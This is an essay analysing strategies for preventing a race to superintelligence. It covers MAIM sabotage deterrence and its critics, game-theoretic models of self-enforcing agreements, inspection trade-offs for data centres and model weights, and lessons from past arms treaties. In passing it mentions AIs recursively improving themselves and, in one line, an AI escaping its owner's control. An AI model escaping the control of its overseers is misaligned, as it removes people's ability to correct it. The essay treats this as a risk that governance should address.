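Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because the automation of research is a trend rather than a single obvious event like the loss of a power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold.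 They expect governments to start with rough lines and refine them in talks, and they point out that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry that poor intelligence could lead states to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM could increase the risk, because a government that has publicly promised to attack has staked its reputation on doing so and may find an ambiguous report harder to ignore.

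States can probably find the biggest data centres with spies and satellites, so the premise holds fairly well for detecting a large project. It holds badly for detecting the project's purpose, because states are much less likely to learn in time that its AIs have started to improve themselves.

### Stopping a project or only delaying it

The argument that sabotage would work depends on how vulnerable AI companies are today. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a racing company would prefer to spend on its models.

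Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Developers who discover a damaged training run can go back to an earlier copy, and physical damage is rarely complete. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them, though he admits that this is a small sample.

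Delaying a rival through sabotage might not change who wins. If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, sabotage would have to delay the Americans by at least that long for China to catch up. If the two sides slow each other down equally, the Americans stay ahead. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

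A threat of delay may also fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. It may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. If success would be worth ten times what the attempt costs, sabotage must have more than a 90 per cent chance of working before stopping becomes the better choice. Rivals could add punishments that reach beyond the AI project, but Abecassis thinks these would carry much higher risks of uncontrolled escalation.

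In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja claim less for MAIM than its name suggests. They say it can be useful even against a rival that races regardless, because the rival has to spend money on protection and has a reason to choose less dangerous methods. They hope it will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a verifiable deterrence regime. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing a rival's model also counts as maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. On this more modest view, sabotage mainly has to cause delay, but states still have to use that time to establish the verifiable regime.

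### Believing the threat

MAIM also requires governments to believe that their rivals would carry out sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a target could deter it. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and Washington might guess this and proceed despite China's threat of sabotage.

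Leaders would also have to be very sure that a rival's AI was about to give it a decisive advantage. Most people now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that intelligence agencies need little justification to spy on AI companies and prepare attacks on them. Such preparation makes a state's ability to attack more credible, but not its leaders' willingness to order an attack.

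Governments may also differ in how seriously they take the prospect of superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, expects China to watch American AI closely and thinks American security is too weak to prevent it. But he notes that more of China's influential figures than America's seem to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares this doubt might ignore a real bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue more generally that MAIM works only if the main parties already believe in it. They warn that, as in nuclear strategy, someone will always be unaware of the doctrine.

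Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find MAIM weak or doubtful on all of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of these points well. They note that MAIM does not depend on surviving a first strike, because sabotage does not have to follow one, and that it does not depend on knowing who was responsible, because a saboteur can stop a project without being identified. Their answer does not resolve the problems of unclear red lines or sabotage that might fail. The defender in the comments conceded that poor visibility of rivals' projects and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence.

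### Keeping the fighting limited

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to know each other's escalation ladders in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage of an AI project for the start of a general war. They also want states to improve their cyberattacks on AI projects so that they don't have to use missiles. They would keep advanced chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, because the threat of escalation does little to deter people who don't care about the consequences.

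Hidden sabotage, at the bottom of the escalation ladder, causes little escalation but sends a weak signal because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary failure, while a missile attack, at the top, sends a clear signal but invites retaliation. If the delays from hidden sabotage aren't enough, as Abecassis expects, a determined state has to escalate further, and the two sides may disagree about how far it can safely go.

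The target of sabotage can also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of hardening AI facilities, hiding their progress and promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening, together with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent. This raises the security dilemma again. The walls and guards that stop a rival's saboteurs also stop thieves and terrorists, so a company that protected its models properly could look as if it were preparing to dominate the world.

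In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during its conflict with the United States. At least one American analyst has since proposed that Washington consider striking Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first. The Iranian attacks show that data centres are easy to hit. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are much weaker evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on its own soil.

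Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest defence is that superintelligence would create these dangers anyway. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race also raises the risk of escalation, but they still count that risk against deterrence. MAIM may well be safer than a race in which nobody has discussed red lines, but that doesn't show it is safer than an agreement to slow down.

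### Taiwan

Taiwan is where a contest over AI could most easily merge with an older dispute. China claims the island, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend it. Abecassis uses this policy as a textbook case of deterrence with an implicit red line. Taiwan is also a weak point in the American AI industry because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) counts destroying chip supply chains and data centres among the extreme forms of sabotage.

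If China were falling behind, it would have a motive to cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. American export controls already limit its access to the best chips, so it might have less to lose than the United States. An attack could slow the growth of computing power over a year or more, but it would not stop an intelligence explosion that ran on chips already in American data centres. If AI drew China into a war over Taiwan, the motive would probably be fear of a lead several years away, added to its political reasons for wanting the island.

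Mixed motives make signals hard to interpret. Washington might mistake a purely political blockade of Taiwan for the first step in crippling American AI, or mistake a blockade meant as a limited warning about AI for the start of an invasion. An escalation ladder for AI can't keep the AI dispute separate from the one over Taiwan, because each side would use the same ships in both.

### What sabotage can and cannot do for an agreement

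The threat of sabotage does not replace an agreement. It may make governments more careful, and they will probably prepare for it whatever anyone recommends. But by itself it leaves the red line vague, gives governments no reliable way to see what rivals are doing, and probably delays those rivals instead of stopping them.

MAIM's defenders have moved towards much the same position. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect threats to push wary states into accepting inspections. Nuclear deterrence also needed treaties to maintain it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. A comparable AI agreement might forbid hidden or heavily fortified data centres. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military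 AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) even counts MAIM as a form of arms control. That description suits MAIM with agreed limits far better than MAIM that relies on threats alone.

Other researchers at RAND would rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever AI-enabled forces a rival develops, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the numerical example, resilience removes the declining state's reason to attack by keeping its chance of winning from falling to 0.1, but it does nothing about an AI that escapes its owner's control.

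Sabotage is more promising as a way to enforce an agreement, provided that the red line is set much earlier. Abecassis suggests drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, both of which outsiders can monitor better than research. This would lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs after its first breach to gain an advantage that the others can no longer undo. A three-month delay achieves little against a project days from success, but if the project still needs 18 months, the delay gives the other parties time to confirm the breach, protest, cut off supplies and restart their own programmes.

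An agreement could also specify in advance which responses to a violation are legitimate, and some proposals would assign a group of states to carry them out. That should make a cyberattack on a forbidden project less likely to start a war. A missile attack on a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would still be dangerous, because the United States or China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Force is therefore a very poor way to routinely punish either of these two leading powers, and an agreement between them would have to give each side better reasons to comply.

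## How an agreement can hold without an enforcer

States can keep an agreement without a higher authority to enforce it if each expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Political scientists call such an agreement self-enforcing. The usual penalty is that the other side stops complying too, so a violator gives up a lasting benefit for a temporary one. This deters cheating only if the other side would notice the breach and respond before the violator gained enough to make cheating worthwhile.

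In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) describes when this kind of reciprocity works. States must expect to deal with each other again and care about those future dealings. They must be able to tell compliance from cheating and to change their own policy in response, though arms makers and defence planners often resist such changes. The outcome of one round also must not transform the next. A state that finds its rival overspending on arms can usually spend more itself the next year, but it may be unable to respond if it loses a war to a surprise attack.

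### How long a breach can stay hidden

Suppose a government values a month of mutual restraint at 4, a month of undetected cheating at 5 and a month of renewed racing at 2. It would cheat if it faced this choice only once. If the choice recurs every month, its decision depends on how much it values the future. Its monthly discount factor, d, is the value it puts on a benefit due next month as a fraction of the value it puts on the same benefit now.

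Permanent compliance is worth 4 + 4d + 4d² + … = 4/(1 − d). If the others take T months to discover a breach and respond, cheating brings 5 a month until then and 2 a month afterwards, or (5 − 3dᵀ)/(1 − d) in total. Compliance is therefore worth at least as much as cheating if dᵀ is at least one third. With d at 0.9, dᵀ is 0.35 after 10 months and 0.31 after 11, so the agreement can hold with a delay of about 10 months.

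| Case | Discount factor | Cheating | Renewed race | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 10 months |
| More patient government | 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 21 months |
| Less patient government | 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 4 months |
| More profitable cheating | 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 3 months |
| Weaker punishment | 0.9 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 months |

A discount factor of 0.9 a month makes a benefit a year away worth only 28 per cent of one today. The factor reflects both impatience and the risk that the agreement will collapse for some other reason. A government that saw an 8 per cent chance of such a collapse every month would discount the agreement's benefits about that steeply even if it were otherwise patient. Oye adds that leaders in their final term are likely to care less about the future than those who hope for re-election.

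With the starting payoffs and an immediate response, a 6 per cent chance of exposing a breach each month is enough to make compliance the better choice, so inspectors don't need to be sure of catching a violator by a fixed date.

### When breakout is faster than the response

All this assumes that the others can still punish the violator when they catch it. Suppose instead that six months of cheating would produce a decisive advantage worth 8 a month, while the others need 10 months to detect the breach and respond. The violator then gets 5 a month for six months and 8 a month from then on. Both are more than the 4 a month it would get by complying, so cheating is the better choice at any discount factor. The threat to resume the race would not deter the violator, because the others would already have lost by the time they responded.

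The time needed to detect a breach, confirm it, decide what to do and carry out the response therefore has to be shorter than the breakout time. This requires much better inspection than a 6 per cent monthly chance of detection, which would leave a violator hidden for six months about 70 per cent of the time. To cut that to 5 per cent, inspectors would need a 39 per cent chance of detection each month. If the response took two of the six months, they would need 53 per cent.

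Breakout time can also shrink while an agreement is in force. Suppose a secret data centre would need 18 months to train a forbidden model, but better algorithms halve the computing required every year. If training began a year later, it would take nine months, and an agreement whose parties take 10 months to respond would no longer be safe. The parties would have to tighten the limits regularly, restrict research on algorithms or respond faster.

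### Why inspection can be too revealing

Agreements to limit arms are uncommon, even though they would save money for every participant in an arms race. Fear of secret cheating can prevent an agreement. A state could relieve that fear by letting inspectors in, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help an enemy in a war or an arms race.

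Inspection must be thorough enough that a state would not benefit from cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also be limited enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which they call the security requirement. If proving compliance takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. Their main model has one state that may arm and another that watches it, but they show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can arm.

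In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspection showed whether each side was complying and nothing else. This would be true even in the breakout case, where a violator could quickly gain a decisive weapon and the other side could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a breach at once and start its response no later than it would have in an open race. It would therefore lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save the costs of the race for as long as the agreement lasted.

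A short breakout time is dangerous mainly because late detection gives the violator a head start. That is only modestly reassuring for AI, since nobody has perfect monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one side can also reward the other for not arming, but a state close to a decisive advantage would demand an enormous reward. They assume, too, that a state can expect only modest progress in any single period, which may not be true of an intelligence explosion.

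They test the theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspections even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Convincing inspections would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

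Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on those would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually agreed to install a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

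This is good evidence that the trade-off matters, and the arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of all military build-ups in the past two centuries. It is weaker evidence that the trade-off is the main obstacle, because Coe and Vaynman chose the periods for their variety and other explanations fit some of them. For example, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, just as the second round of missile talks began, and might have accepted inspectors anyway. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

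### Model weights and data centres

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines dual-use technology in general. In Katzke and Futerman's summary, it argues that inspectors have to look more closely when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated into the economy and armed forces. AI in general has both problems.

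Model weights (a model's internal numbers) are the hardest thing to inspect without giving the technology away, because an inspector who can read them can usually copy them, and a copy is the finished product. A missile inspector might learn useful details, but the inspector's country would still have to build the missile. Data centres are easier to inspect because inspectors can count chips without reading what is stored on them.

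| What inspectors see | What it helps to prove | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The outside of a data centre and its power use | Whether a large site exists | Little that satellites don't already show |
| The chips and cooling equipment | How much computing the site can do | Weak points for sabotage |
| Records of the work on the chips | Whether a forbidden training run took place | Training methods, customers and military projects |
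| The model weights | What the model can do | The model itself |

Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI. They suggest keeping its computers separate from those that run military AI. At new sites, this could protect many secrets at little cost, but it would be harder at existing data centres that serve many customers.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes much more intrusive checks. Inspectors would work beside laboratory staff, question them and direct AI agents to search company data for violations. This would probably make a forbidden training run at a declared site very hard to hide. The inspectors would also learn how the laboratory trains its models, knowledge most valuable to a trailing rival. The leader therefore has more technical secrets to lose, while a government as closed as China's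 may worry more about what inspectors learn about its internal affairs.

A third party could inspect and report only whether a state had complied. In principle this removes the trade-off, but each side has to trust that the inspectors are unbiased and aren't spying for the other side. After what happened in Iraq, a government could reasonably doubt both. Instruments that measured a chip's work without reading its data would require less trust, like the sensor at the missile factory.

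### When one side gains more

A state may refuse an agreement that would benefit it if its rival would benefit more, which scholars call the problem of relative gains. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco expressed a deal's value to a state as V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap. Suppose that, compared with racing, an AI agreement would bring the United States a gain of 3 and China a gain of 5. If k is 1, the United States values the deal at 1 and accepts it, but if k is 2, it values the deal at −1 and refuses.

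Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states care about unequal gains only when a partner could use its extra gains to attack them successfully. If war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, they can accept an unequal bargain. So the United States and China should worry less about unequal gains while their nuclear deterrents are secure, and far more if AI is about to make one side dominant.

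The number of states matters too, as Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). Suppose each state judges a deal by its own gain minus the average gain of all the others. In a world of two states, the deal above is worth −2 to the side that gains 3. If a third state gains nothing, the others' average gain falls to 2.5 and the deal is worth 0.5 to that side. With 10 states, it is worth about 2.4. Refusing to cooperate with one partner hurts a state more when many others might pull ahead.

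But the calculation gives every other state equal weight, and Washington worries far more about China than about Brazil. Concern about relative gains is therefore likely to be a serious obstacle to an agreement on AI, where only two countries are near the frontier.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply this reasoning to American policy. They say China wants limits on AI because it is behind and would gain from slowing the United States. They also expect China to cheat while American law forces American companies to comply. Better verification could address the concern about cheating. Whether limits favour the trailing side depends on their terms. A common ceiling above China's present level would let it catch up, while a freeze of each side at its present level would preserve the American lead.

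States that want an advantage can still reach a deal. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), successful arms agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage. But seeking an advantage does make bargaining harder. James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states which care a lot about the future have more reason both to keep an agreement and to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for a long time. In an AI race, the technology keeps advancing while states bargain.

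### What more parties add, and what they cost

Oye notes that a single supplier can break an embargo by selling the target what it needs. An agreement enforced through the supply of chips would therefore need at least Taiwan, the Netherlands and the two leading powers, and probably the countries that rent out computing power. More members could also share the cost of inspections and, by restricting trade together, could give a violator more to lose.

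More members also make an agreement harder to reach and maintain. Each new party has its own interests and may be too short-sighted or badly governed to comply. Some states will free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint while accepting no limits themselves. Others will refuse to join unless they are paid. If a treaty needed 20 states and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all of them would join would be only 36 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if it needed two.

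Punishment also gets more complicated as more states join. Between two states, renewed racing hurts the violator and the state that responds. Among 20, it also hurts the 18 others, who did nothing wrong and may start racing too. Oye compares this with 1914, when alliances made retaliation against one state in effect retaliation against all its allies. A large agreement therefore needs penalties that fall mainly on the violator, such as stopping its chip deliveries, and a way to decide on them quickly. If every member had a veto, the violator could block its own punishment.

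### A two-power core or a universal treaty

A universal AI treaty could easily come too late if a long list of states had to ratify it first. The 1996 nuclear test ban has still not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, several of which have refused. A universal treaty might, however, seem fairer to countries that have no frontier AI but would suffer from a disaster.

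A core agreement between the United States and China could start sooner, but Oye warns that small groups usually gain less from cooperation and leave outsiders worse off. Outsiders may then try to break up the arrangement or enlarge it. In the 1930s, exclusive trade deals led Britain to protect its access to imperial markets and the United States to seek more open trade with chosen partners. Countries excluded from the AI agreement might likewise build data centres beyond its reach or ask to join.

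The better choice for now is probably a core agreement that includes the main chip suppliers from the start and lets other countries join on published terms. Access to advanced chips would give them a strong reason to accept inspections. The case for a universal treaty would be stronger if dozens of countries could afford to train a dangerous model, because one could then be built even if the two leading powers fully restrained themselves.

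### Does an agreement need the balance it is meant to replace?

A self-enforcing agreement depends on each side's power to retaliate. But the case for an AI agreement is that one state might gain so much power that others can no longer retaliate effectively. If that happened, the agreement could fail for the same reason as the balance of power.

In the starting example, a renewed race is worth only 2 to a violator because its rival can still compete. If the violator were far enough ahead for the race to be worth 3.5, it would cheat unless the others could respond within about three months. If the race were worth more than 4, the violator would abandon the agreement openly, and even perfect inspection would not stop it.

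Colin Gray made a broader version of this objection in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to achieve it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, similarly argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Opposed aims alone don't prove this. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides are in conflict, but an agreement can still hold if inspection is good and safe enough. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries only need to agree on which catastrophes to avoid, and to make cheating visible and damaging to the cheater. But neither argument helps if the victim of a breach has become too weak to respond.

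Two states can best guard against losing the balance of power between them by agreeing to limits while they are still close in capability. The limits can keep either from pulling far enough ahead to ignore the other. Both then still have reason to avoid a renewed race, and each can still punish a breach. The agreement thus helps preserve the balance it depends on. The states could begin with small steps, as Oye recommends for disarmament, so that neither loses much if the other cheats early on.

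States can deter cheating by threatening to resume the race, but the chips and researchers they would need to do so could also be used to cheat. Keeping them ready makes retaliation faster but shortens everyone's breakout time, and giving them up does the reverse. Penalties outside AI would ease this conflict, since a state can cut off trade without keeping a training cluster on standby. China, for instance, refines most of the world's rare earths and could withhold them if the United States broke the agreement. Such penalties would not stop a state that already had a decisive advantage.

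The other difficulty is political. While two states are evenly matched, the danger seems distant and both see a chance to gain by racing. Once one pulls ahead, the other becomes eager to negotiate, but the leader has less reason to agree. The United States and China are probably still close enough for an agreement to preserve the balance between them, though that could soon change as AI research accelerates.

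## What past arms treaties restrained

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Some of these were terms that victors imposed on losers, which are a poor guide to what rivals will accept freely. The seven cases below are better known and more relevant to AI. The same four questions apply to each: what the parties counted, how they checked compliance, how their behavior changed, and what ended the arrangement.

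| Agreement | Things counted | Checks | Change in behaviour | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Open shipyards, exchanged data, spies | Battleship building almost stopped, cruiser building grew | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Uranium and atomic plants | International ownership and inspection | None | The Soviet Union rejected it |
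| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Civilian nuclear material | International inspectors | Few new nuclear states | Still in force |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile launchers and interceptors | Satellites | Few defences, but more warheads | SALT I's limits lapsed in 1977, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nothing | None | Open programmes ended, but a secret one grew | Still in force |
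| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors and satellites | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START (2010) | Deployed strategic warheads, missiles and bombers | Inspections, exchanged data, satellites | Both sides kept within equal ceilings | Expired in February 2026 |

### Battleships and the ships nobody capped

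After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy, agreeing to scrap dozens of ships, some half built, and to start almost no new battleships for ten years. Britain and the United States could keep 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan accepted a smaller share partly because the Americans and British promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, which made its smaller fleet strong enough for defence.

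The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The battleship race stopped for more than a decade, and the navies competed in areas the treaty left open. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, so the navies built many close to that size. Britain, Japan and the United States did not agree on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines until 1930. Japan also turned two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and later used both in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

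Some Japanese cruisers exceeded their declared weight, but this cheating did not end the treaty. Many Japanese naval officers resented the unequal ratio, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

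In March 1946 a group of American scientists and officials proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under international ownership. They did not think that inspecting national plants would be enough. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would have given a United Nations agency control of all uranium and of every plant that could make material for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the agency would have spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would hold most of them if the scheme collapsed. The group thus tried to preserve a balance of power even if the agreement failed.

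Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, made it much tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

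The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and it left each country to punish its own violators. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

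Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and their warning proved much more accurate.

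Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Because only one side had the bomb, any sequence of steps would have exposed either the Americans, if they disarmed first, or the Soviets, if they revealed their secrets first. An AI leader that overestimated its lead, as Groves did, would have a similar reason to delay an agreement, and could keep delaying until its rival had caught up.

### Missiles that satellites could count

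Fujimoto and Benz trace the start of serious nuclear arms control to the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States and the search for new advantages was making deterrence less stable. In 1972 the two governments signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

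The United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's missile silos and large radars by satellite without letting in inspectors, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that the ABM Treaty did not allow. The Soviet government took six years to admit the violation, but that delay was tolerable because one radar could not make the Soviet Union safe from thousands of warheads.

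The agreements limited what satellites could see, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their strategic arsenals grew by thousands of warheads over the decade. The ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences, by contrast, held for 30 years. *The Purposes of Arms Control* uses the treaty as its main example of an agreement that served several purposes at once, so officials who disagreed about the point of arms control could still support it. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002, mainly because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea.

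### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action against itself.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. The Soviet programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

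The convention deserves little credit for the end of the American programme either, because Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. The other of the two largest programmes, the Soviet one, grew after the ban. The convention did help to make these weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to having them. But attempts to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

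### Inspectors at the factory gate

In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel to discuss a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). As Vaynman recounts, they were still arguing about how much verification to demand and whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty three months later.

By 1991 the two countries had destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. About two thirds of the 2,692 missiles were Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. A complete ban was easier to verify than a limit on numbers would have been, because finding a single missile would prove a violation.

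The Soviet SS-25 was the hardest missile to check, because the treaty allowed it but it looked from the outside like the banned SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. This worked only because the two types gave off different radiation.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended as planned in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. China had never joined the treaty and had meanwhile built hundreds of the kind of missile the other two countries had given up. This made the treaty less attractive to Washington even apart from the Russian breach.

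### Many parties on unequal terms

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States keep nuclear weapons, but they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire such weapons, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track these parties' nuclear material. The agency assumes that a first bomb might need as little as eight kilograms of plutonium, so its accounts have to be precise.

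Nearly every state, about 190 in all, has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined and gave up the weapons on their territory. These results are partly due to the treaty, but the United States also protected allies that might otherwise have built bombs, and it pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop trying.

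India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some members cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sought the right to look beyond declared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

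*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an explanation by Boudreaux and colleagues for why Moscow supported the NPT after rejecting the Baruch Plan. The Baruch Plan looked to the Soviet Union like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By the time of the NPT, the two superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty's unequal terms disadvantaged third countries, but many of them benefited because their neighbours gave up nuclear weapons too.

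### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons or some of Russia's newest systems. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that in 2021 some experts wanted only a short extension, on condition that Russia negotiate over these weapons, but the Biden administration agreed to a five-year extension without conditions.

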